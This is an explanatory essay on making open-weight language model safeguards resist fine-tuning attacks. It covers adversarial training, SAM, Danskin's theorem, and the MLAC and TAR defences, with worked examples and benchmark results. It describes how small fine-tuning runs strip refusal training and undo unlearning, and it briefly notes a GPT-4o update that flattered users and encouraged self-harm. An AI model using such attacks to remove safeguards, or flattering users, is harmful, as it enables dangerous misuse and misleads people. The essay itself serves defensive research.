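# What adversarial training on inputs teaches about making model weights resistant to tampering

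## Attacks on a model's inputs and attacks on its weights

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network behave well under attack. During training, the developer alters each input in the most damaging way possible within set limits, then trains the network to get the altered input right. Researchers first developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. More recently, they have tried using it to defend against attacks on the weights of language models that anyone can download. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need clever inputs, because they can retrain the model until it loses a safeguard its developer built in, such as refusing to help with weapons. *Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard survives such retraining, measured by how much effort an attacker needs to remove it.

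Defending against attacks on a model's inputs and defending against attacks on its weights look like very similar problems, which is why it is tempting to borrow methods from the first for the second. Judging how similar they are requires a few terms.

### Weights, loss, gradient and fine-tuning

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a model with one weight could predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by that weight. If the weight is 2 euros per kilometre, the model predicts 6 euros for a 3-kilometre trip. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which it also uses to compute an output from an input.

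The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and training aims to make it small. If the model predicts a fare of 6 euros and the true fare was 9, the squared-error loss is (6 − 9)² = 9. Language models mostly use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text. This loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred.

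The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each number changes. For the taxi weight it is −18, so raising the weight lowers the loss. A training step moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.01, the weight goes from 2 to 2.18, the prediction to 6.54 and the loss to about 6.05. The model learns the tariff by repeating this step over many examples.

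We can also calculate how the loss changes with the *distance*, and here that gradient is −12. Somebody who can misreport the trip by up to a tenth of a kilometre would make the prediction worst by reporting 2.9 kilometres. The prediction then falls to 5.80 and the loss rises to 10.24. The loss is usually written $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the right answer. An attack on inputs changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ alone, while an attack on weights changes $\theta$.

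Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far fewer examples. If the taxi model has learned 3 euros per kilometre in one city and then sees a handful of fares from a city that charges 5, its weight climbs towards 5. For a chat model, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for a weight change $\Delta\theta$:

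$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ is the standing instructions placed before it, and $a_i$ is the answer that the person doing the fine-tuning wants. Fine-tuning searches for the change to the weights that makes the wanted answers most probable. A *fine-tuning attack* is the same procedure with answers that the developer meant to prevent.

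Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, gets around this. A layer's weights form a matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes it and trains only an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. If $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows (a "rank" of 2), together they hold 49,152. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the result like any other model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3. The method reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

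That matters for safety because it lets attackers fine-tune a model with little compute. A low rank limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move in any of them. The next part needs attacks that move the weights only a limited distance, and using LoRA doesn't guarantee that.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could take a picture that a network classified correctly, add a change that a person could hardly see, and get a wrong label. They named the results adversarial examples. In one set of demonstrations the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. To find the change $r$, they looked for the smallest one that produced a chosen wrong label $l$:

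$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition just keeps the result a legal picture, with all $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced networks' accuracy to 0%. The changes also carried over between networks. Examples built to fool a simple linear classifier raised a two-layer network's error to 48%, while random noise about twice as large raised it to only 5%. So the weak spots are rare enough that random noise seldom hits them, yet separately trained networks share some of them.

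*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the way many tiny changes to an input add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If every value is raised by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowered by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values. If the average weight has size 1 and each value changes by 0.01, the sum grows by about 31.

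This argument turns the earlier search around. In place of the smallest change that does the job, one fixes the size of the change and asks for the most damage within it. The set of permitted changes is the *perturbation ball*: every change no larger than $\varepsilon$. "Larger" needs a definition, and the common choice for images is the biggest change to any single number, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, with $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other pixel has the same freedom. (For weights one can draw the same kind of ball, and the custom is to write its radius $\rho$.)

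The linear argument also yields an attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. So every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the GoogLeNet network's label for a photograph by using an $\varepsilon$ equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They also attacked pictures of handwritten digits with a much larger $\varepsilon$ that still left the digits legible. One network mislabelled 89.4% of these pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

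FGSM is exact if the loss really is a straight line in $x$. Usually it bends, and then a big step along the starting slope can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks at the slope again before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the perturbation ball, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, if the pixel that began at 100 is now at 107 and the gradient is positive, the step moves it to 109 and the projection moves it back to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball, and an attacker with enough time can restart it from many such points.

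### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In words, the defender chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over examples $x$ with right answers $y$, *after* an attacker has added the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each example. The defender commits to the weights first, and the attacker then sees them and chooses a new $\delta$ for each example.

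This is called *min-max training*. The maximisation inside the brackets is the *inner attack*, and the defender's updates to the weights form the *outer loop*. In practice, the defender takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each, and then does an ordinary training step on the altered pictures with their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 in a ball of radius 8, which is enough for a pixel to move from its original value to the edge and then reverse direction.

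The formula is appealing because a value near zero guarantees that no change in $S$ fools the model, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. The guarantee covers only changes in $S$, and it holds only if the inner attack finds the true maximum. Nobody can verify this for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of test pictures, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. If that is typical, it hardly matters which maximum PGD finds. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients. Danskin's theorem supports the outer loop, which updates the weights. It implies that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for improving the worst case, so one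 can train on the attacked picture as if it were ordinary data. The theorem's assumptions fail for real networks, because the loss has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues justified using it by showing that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, a model's accuracy on inputs that an attacker has perturbed. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD. This was a real gain at the time, though far from a solution.

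### Why ordinary safeguards fail once the weights are open

A company that serves a language model from its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts and patch the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines which protections remain once the weights are public. Users can switch off any filter that ships with the model, nobody can monitor them centrally, and the developer can't take the model back. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but it has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The only protection left is whatever the developer can build into the weights themselves, which an attacker can edit.

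The standard protection of that kind is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested how well it survives further fine-tuning on Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. They scored each model on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but fine-tuning on at most 100 harmful examples largely removed its effect in both models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, at a cost of less than 20 US cents. The models also complied with harmful instructions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened refusals, though less, so users can weaken a model's protection without intending to.

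The GPT-3.5 result shows that a fine-tuning attack doesn't require downloading the weights. But a provider that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the data and withdraw the fine-tuned model, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights.

If a model can be prompted or trained out of refusing, it may be better for it not to know the dangerous material at all. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove a body of knowledge while leaving the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an unlearning method and a test for it, and presented the method mainly as a tool for models that a company runs behind its own service. Unlearning makes sense in that setting, because a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. The paper also reported that adversarial prompts did not bring the knowledge back.

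*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites work that broke state-of-the-art unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model a field of biology, so the knowledge must have been in the model all along, and the unlearning had only blocked access to it.

One response is to act before the model has learned the material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that filtering the pretraining data resists fine-tuning longer than unlearning afterwards does. They also suppressed a subject during pretraining, using medicine as a stand-in for something dangerous. With suppression, an attacker fine-tuning a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as with filtering alone.

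Researchers disagree about how to interpret results like the one for filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the apparent resistance of a filtered model can easily be reproduced in an unfiltered one, just by rewriting how its weights enter the computation. The taxi model shows how this is possible. Writing the weight 2 as 0.1 × 20 leaves every prediction the same. But if training adjusts only the 20, a step at the old learning rate moves the tariff one hundredth as far. The model then appears resistant, but an attacker can cancel the effect by multiplying the learning rate by a hundred. The paper's argument is about filtering, so whether it applies to suppression during pretraining would have to be examined separately. Still, it suggests that a model may be slow to fine-tune only because of the attacker's settings.

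Researchers in this field don't expect any safeguard to last forever. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. So a claim of tamper resistance means little without an *attack budget*, meaning the training steps, data, computation and tuning runs the attacker is allowed.

Experiments on suppressed knowledge mostly rely on two multiple-choice tests. The current version of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which Li and colleagues chose to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Researchers use it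 to check that a safeguard hasn't badly damaged the model's other abilities. Guessing scores 25% on either test. A defender wants the released model to score near 25% on WMDP and as high as before on MMLU. It is harder to keep *post-attack accuracy*, the WMDP score after a fine-tuning attack, near 25% too. Li and colleagues note that although a low WMDP score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, a high score doesn't show that the model could combine what it knows to do so.

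### From inputs to weights

Refusal training and unlearning, like the training of image classifiers before 2014, prepare a model for current conditions but not for what an attacker will do next. The natural remedy is to keep the min-max formula but have the attacker change the weights $\theta$ instead of the input $x$. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) do roughly this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using simulated fine-tuning runs as the inner attack.

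The analogy is imperfect, and some of the differences are visible in the formulas. In the Mądry objective, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. A fine-tuning attacker instead *minimises* a loss of their own choosing, on data the defender has never seen. The ball around a picture also has a basis in human perception, because a person looking at the altered picture still sees a frog. Weights have no comparable limit, and an attacker who has downloaded a model can change them as much as they like, provided the model stays useful. Seven gradient steps on a small picture also take little compute, while a realistic fine-tuning attack runs for hundreds of steps on the whole model, and the defender would have to simulate it repeatedly.

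From work on inputs, researchers have learned a good deal about how strong the inner attack has to be, how robustness decays during training, and how defences come to look better than they are. Each of these lessons rests on assumptions that held for images and often didn't need to be stated. Which of the lessons also hold for weights, and why?

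## Min-max training over weights: bounded perturbations and simulated fine-tuning

Researchers use the term "min-max training over weights" for two problems. In one, the attacker can make any change to the weights up to a fixed size. In the other, the attacker fine-tunes the released weights for a fixed number of steps. The formulas and much of the code look alike, but Danskin's theorem, which adversarial training on inputs relies on, covers bounded changes to the weights and not fine-tuning.

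Defenders use both versions. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen published defences against malicious fine-tuning by the form of their training loss. One of the two largest groups trains against a bounded change to the weights, and the other, about the same size, trains against a simulated attack. The other methods try to scramble the model's internal representation of harmful text, or to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities.

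### Bounded changes to the weights

The bounded version began as a way to make networks more accurate, with no real attacker in mind. Two networks can have the same loss on their training data and still differ on new data. One suspected reason is sharpness: the loss may be low at the exact weights that training found but rise steeply around them. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, therefore looked for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Their method, SAM, aims at

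$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)$$

where $L$ is the average loss on the training data. (They also add a small penalty on large weights.) This is the Mądry objective with the perturbation ball moved from the input to the weights. The size $\|\delta\|_2$ is now the ordinary length of the change, taken over all the weights together. A single $\delta$ also has to serve a whole batch of examples, whereas an attacker on inputs picks a new one for each picture.

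Each SAM update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ along that gradient, so that the loss rises.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and take an ordinary training step there, using the gradient from step 3.

Step 2 is the inner attack. It follows the same reasoning as FGSM, since on a straight slope the most damaging change of length $\rho$ points directly uphill:

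$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}$$

A SAM update takes two gradient computations where ordinary training takes one, so Foret and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained networks twice as many passes over the data. SAM still did better, lowering the error of one standard network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. They also compared the single uphill step with several projected steps. For most of training, one step found a point with nearly as high a loss as several did, though the approximation got worse near the end.

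Foret and colleagues chose $\rho$ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5 by accuracy on held-out images, so the radius reflects what helps a classifier, not how far a real attacker would move the weights. Some unlearning methods turn SAM into a defence by replacing $L$ with a loss that measures safe behaviour. Other methods in this group, such as Vaccine, perturb the model's internal activations instead of its weights. As with inputs, a defence that fully solved the bounded problem would hold against every attack that keeps the weights inside the ball, whatever data or optimiser the attacker used.

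### Danskin's theorem

In any min-max problem, the defender needs to know how the *worst-case* loss changes with $\theta$. This seems hard to compute because the attacker's worst change $\delta^*$ also depends on $\theta$. If the defender adjusts the weights, the attack will change slightly too, and one would expect the gradient to account for that.

Danskin's theorem makes this unnecessary. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss at weights $\theta$ under the change $\delta$, and let the worst-case loss be

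$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$$

Suppose that $S$ is a closed and bounded set that doesn't depend on $\theta$, and that $g$ and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous. If exactly one change $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then $\varphi$ has a gradient at $\theta$, and

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The defender can find the worst change, then compute the gradient with that change held fixed.

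The chain rule shows why this works. With a single weight and a single number to attack, the full derivative is

$$\varphi'(\theta)=\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial g}{\partial\delta}\cdot\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}$$

The second term, the attacker's response, vanishes wherever the worst change lies in $S$. If the worst change is inside $S$, it sits at a peak of the loss, where the slope $\partial g/\partial\delta$ is zero. If it is at an endpoint of the permitted interval and the loss is still rising there, a tiny adjustment to $\theta$ leaves it at that endpoint, so $d\delta^*/d\theta$ is zero. With more dimensions, the worst change can move along the edge of the ball, but the loss is flat in those directions, since otherwise another point on the edge would be worse.

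This means the defender only needs to know which change is worst. The gradient is the same whether PGD, an exhaustive search or a lucky guess found that change, so researchers working on inputs could swap one attack for another inside the training loop without changing anything else.

Even on inputs, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because PGD only approximates the maximum. Adversarial training still tends to work against the kind of perturbation used in training, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes.

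The theorem also requires the worst change to be unique. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) points out that otherwise the worst-case loss may have no gradient, only subgradients, which are a weaker substitute. For example, suppose the tariff in the earlier taxi model has reached 3 euros per kilometre, the trip is 3 kilometres and the true fare is 9 euros. If someone can misreport the distance by a tenth of a kilometre, reports of 2.9 and 3.1 both give the worst-case loss of 0.09. One training step on only the 2.9 report, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises the tariff to about 3.017. This increases the worst-case loss to about 0.125, which now comes from the 3.1 report.

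In this example 3 euros was already the best tariff, so any step would have done harm. With many weights, a step can do harm even when a better one exists. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the problem to relying on a single adversarial example, because making a model less sensitive to one attack can make it more sensitive to another. So Mądry and colleagues were too optimistic in treating the gradient at any one worst-case input as a direction that improves the worst case. A defender can do better by considering several near-worst attacks when choosing the step.

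Danskin's theorem applies to bounded weight changes with $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta+\delta)$. The exact gradient is the ordinary gradient of $L$ at the worst point in the ball. SAM uses this rule with its approximate worst point. When Foret and colleagues fully differentiated their approximation, they got an additional term, containing second derivatives, that describes how $\hat\delta$ shifts as $\theta$ changes. They dropped it to save computation. The theorem explains why that is reasonable, because the term would have been zero if the inner step had found the exact worst change.

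Foret and colleagues also tested the omission by training a network on CIFAR-10 with and without the term for the attacker's response. The two versions gave updates in almost the same direction during the first half of training, then diverged. The network trained without the term ended with the lower test error. They had no explanation for this.

### When the attacker fine-tunes

In the other problem, the attacker doesn't choose a point from a ball. They start at the released weights $\theta_0=\theta$ and repeat a training step $K$ times:

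$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-a\,\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta_k)$$

Here $L_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's loss, for instance on text about a forbidden subject, and $a$ is the attacker's learning rate. The defender chooses the starting point $\theta$ to minimise $L_{\text{def}}(\theta_K)$, the defender's own loss *after* the attack.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, built an early defence of this type, meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. Meta-learning usually means preparing a model so that later fine-tuning goes quickly. MLAC has the opposite aim for one harmful task. Ideally, a person who fine-tunes the protected model for that task should do no better than if they had started from random weights, given the same data and the same amount of tuning. The objective is

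$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{good}}(\theta)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)$$

The first term keeps the model good at a desired task. The second rewards the defender when the harmful loss stays high during the simulated attack.

Henderson and colleagues took two measures to keep the simulated attacker from being too weak. First, the outer loop trains the attacker's learning rate and the starting values of its final layer to make the attack succeed. This layer turns the model's internal output into an answer. Second, they fit the best simple correction to the model's outputs before measuring the harmful loss. Without the correction, a defender could make the loss on yes-or-no questions very high by training the model to answer every question wrongly, even though an attacker could simply reverse the answers.

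Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to keep recognising a person's profession but become hard to train to recognise their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialised model learned the harmful task from ten examples. After 50,000 outer steps, they gave an attacker 50 fine-tuning trials to find good settings, and repeated this search six times. At every amount of data they tried, the protected model recognised gender about as well as a randomly initialised one. An older method, which tries to erase the information without simulating any fine-tuning, didn't hinder the attacker.

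This is a good result against a fairly careful attacker, but it was shown only on a tiny model and one yes-or-no task. The defender also knew in advance which task to block.

Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to simulated fine-tuning, for two reasons. First, the endpoint is where a particular training run is after $K$ steps, so it depends on the starting point and isn't the worst choice from a fixed set of changes. Second, the attacker and defender may optimise different losses. The argument that made the response term vanish needs the endpoint to be a maximum of $L_{\text{def}}$. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who does as well as possible reaches such a maximum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. A fine-tuning attacker only lowers $L_{\text{att}}$, so even complete success need not maximise $L_{\text{def}}$.

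In MLAC, the attacker and defender use the same harmful loss with opposite signs, so mismatched losses aren't the main problem. The argument still fails because the attacker usually hasn't reached the minimum of the harmful loss after $K$ steps, so the result depends on the starting point.

The defender therefore has to differentiate through the attack. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{def}}(\theta_K)=J^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{def}}(\theta_K),\qquad J=(I-aH_{K-1})\cdots(I-aH_1)(I-aH_0)$$

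where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. It records how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The matrix $J$ measures how much the endpoint moves when the starting point moves. If $J$ is close to the identity matrix $I$, shifting the start shifts the endpoint by the same amount. If $J$ is close to zero, the attack ends in nearly the same place regardless of where it began, and the defender has almost no influence over the outcome.

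### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight shows how quickly that influence can disappear. Let the attacker's loss be

$$L_{\text{att}}(\theta)=\tfrac12 h(\theta-c)^2$$

so the attacker wants to bring the weight to $c$, and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $h(\theta-c)$, and one step at learning rate $a$ multiplies the distance to $c$ by $1-ah$. After $K$ steps, the remaining distance is

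$$\theta_K-c=(1-ah)^K(\theta-c)$$

With $h=1$ and $a=0.1$, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so 43% of the original distance is left after 8 steps and 0.12% after 64.

A defender who wants the attacker's final loss to be high gains almost nothing from a worse starting point once the attack is long enough. Suppose the defender releases a weight at a distance of 2 from $c$. After 64 steps, the distance is about 0.0024. Releasing the weight twice as far away would leave the attacker 0.0047 from $c$, which makes no practical difference. To leave the attacker at a distance of 2 after 64 steps, the defender would have to start almost 1,700 away.

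The exact gradient of the final loss, $\tfrac12 h(1-ah)^{2K}(\theta-c)^2$, with respect to the starting weight is $h(1-ah)^{2K}(\theta-c)$. The defender could instead use the rule that Danskin's theorem justifies for bounded changes, which is to hold the attacker's change fixed and use the gradient at the endpoint, $h(1-ah)^{K}(\theta-c)$. This first-order gradient treats $J$ as 1, so it is too large by a factor of $1/(1-ah)^K$.

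| Attack on a weight at distance 2 from $c$ | Distance afterwards | Exact gradient | Gradient measured at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded change of 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 fine-tuning steps | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 64 fine-tuning steps | 0.0024 | 0.0000028 | 0.0024 |

The endpoint gradient overstates the effect of moving the start by a factor of 2.3 for 8 steps and about 850 for 64 steps.

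The bounded attacker in the first row has the opposite goal, as in SAM, and pushes the weight *away* from $c$ to raise a loss that the defender wants low. The worst permitted change takes the distance from 2 to 2.5. If the defender then moves the weight slightly closer to $c$, the attacked weight moves closer by the same amount, so the endpoint gradient of 2.5 is exact. It is also exact when the roles are reversed. A bounded attacker who pulls the weight *towards* $c$ ends at a distance of 1.5, and the exact gradient is 1.5. Both gradients are exact because the limit on the attacker's change doesn't depend on the starting weight, whereas fine-tuning shrinks the distance by an amount that does.

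The endpoint gradient is more misleading when the attacker and defender have different losses. Suppose the defender's loss is instead $\tfrac12(\theta-b)^2$, with $b$ at a distance of 3 from $c$. After 64 steps, the attacked weight is practically at $c$, so the endpoint gradient is about 3 in size, while the true effect of moving the start is about 0.0035. With a shared loss, the endpoint gradient shrank as the attack succeeded, but here it stays large, so a defender who follows it will keep making big updates that the attacker undoes almost completely.

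A very short simulated attack avoids most of this. With a single step, the endpoint gradient is only about 11% too large. Some defences use just one step, such as Booster, which penalises how much a single simulated step reduces the harmful loss, according to Zloczower and colleagues. If that step has a fixed length, it is essentially SAM's inner step taken downhill on the harmful loss. So bounded perturbations and simulated fine-tuning are nearly the same for a single step and differ more as $K$ grows.

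### What the example leaves out

In the example, the curvature $h$ is the same everywhere, so the defender can resist only by starting further from $c$. In a real network the curvature varies, and the defender can look for a region where the attacker's loss is flat. With $h=0.01$ and the same learning rate, 94% of the initial distance to $c$ would remain after 64 steps. Flattening the loss slows the attack far more than starting further away does, at least until the attacker raises the learning rate.

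The example is a one-weight quadratic, so it also has only one minimum and no saddle points. Henderson and colleagues hoped that MLAC would place a model near a poor local minimum or a saddle point of the harmful loss, where gradient descent struggles to escape, while the desired task remained easy. They acknowledged that an attacker could escape by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

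With many weights, $J$ also acts differently in different directions. Fine-tuning quickly undoes the defender's changes in directions where the attacker's loss is steeply curved, but largely preserves them where it is nearly flat. The exact gradient contains the second derivatives, so it emphasizes the directions where changes survive. The endpoint gradient leaves them out, so it can give the wrong relative importance to the weights as well as the wrong overall size for the effect. A smaller learning rate for the defender would fix only the size.

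### How TAR trains against fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues applied their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about eight billion weights. Henderson and colleagues could differentiate through an entire inner training run because BERT-tiny is so small. Doing this for 64 steps on the Llama model would require an enormous amount of memory, so Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as $\theta$ plus the change that the attack made, and treat the change as a constant when computing the gradient. This sets $J$ to the identity matrix. The shortcut is standard in meta-learning, where researchers use it to prepare models for fast fine-tuning.

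In code, the shortcut looks just like SAM. The defender moves to the attacked weights, computes a gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies it. SAM leaves out the response term because it would be zero if the inner attack were exact. That reason doesn't carry over to simulated fine-tuning, where the term becomes more important as the inner attack becomes more complete. If the attack always reached the same minimum, the response term would exactly cancel the rest of the gradient.

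TAR begins with a safeguard that needn't survive fine-tuning. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to produce meaningless activations on text about the forbidden subject. They assigned each token a fixed random vector and pushed the model's activations for that token towards it. At the same time, they trained on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities.

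The adversarial phase then repeats the following outer step 750 times:

1. Pick one of six simulated attackers, who differ in their learning rate and in the text they train on.
2. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps as that attacker would.
3. At intervals along this run, measure the tamper-resistance loss on text from the forbidden subject that the simulated attacker didn't train on, and add up the resulting gradients.
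4. Restore the weights from before the attack, and compute a second gradient for a retain loss on harmless text.
5. Update the restored weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

Measuring the loss at several points lets each simulated run cover attacks of different lengths, because the first eight steps of a 64-step attack are also a complete eight-step attack. It may also make the first-order shortcut less harmful. In the one-weight example, the shortcut's gradient is too large by only a factor of 1.5 after four steps, so the early measurements are more reliable than the late ones. But Tamirisa and colleagues introduced this method to save computation, and they didn't compare the shortcut's gradients with exact ones. Even with the saving, one 64-step run per outer step adds up to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

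In symbols, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The expectation in TAR's objective averages over the simulated attackers, whereas the Mądry objective takes a maximum. TAR therefore trains against typical members of a chosen set of attacks, and a low value of the objective does not guarantee resistance to the worst one. For biology, the weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was 4 and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ was 1.

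For dangerous knowledge, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the *negative entropy* of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text, and it is highest when all of them are equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 such pieces, so its maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of that number, about 11.76. At that maximum, the correct piece always has a probability of 1/128,256, so the attacker's loss is also 11.76. If the attacker brings their loss near zero, the model must be confident, which means its entropy is low. Raising the entropy throughout the attack therefore works against the attacker.

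The defender could instead maximise the attacker's loss, as in MLAC, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this mostly blocked the beginning of an attack. A model that confidently predicts the wrong word gives the attacker a very high loss, but its entropy is close to zero. TAR therefore penalises such a model, while MLAC's objective favours it unless something like the correction for flipped labels prevents this.

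The retain loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The first term of the retain loss, $L_{\text{LM}}$, is the usual loss for predicting harmless text $x$. The second penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations $h_\theta(x)$ and those of the model with weights $\theta_{G_0}$, which had only the initial safeguard. Without the retain loss, the defender could satisfy the rest of the objective by filling the model with noise.

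### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the defended model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long, and ran each three times with different random seeds. On the biology questions in WMDP, the model averaged 35.2% accuracy after the attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. Models protected by four other unlearning methods averaged between 61% and 66% after the same attacks. The defended model scored closer to guessing in chemistry (27.1%) and computer security (28.6%), but the undefended model also scored much lower in those subjects (47.8% and 46.4%). The defense noticeably reduced general accuracy.

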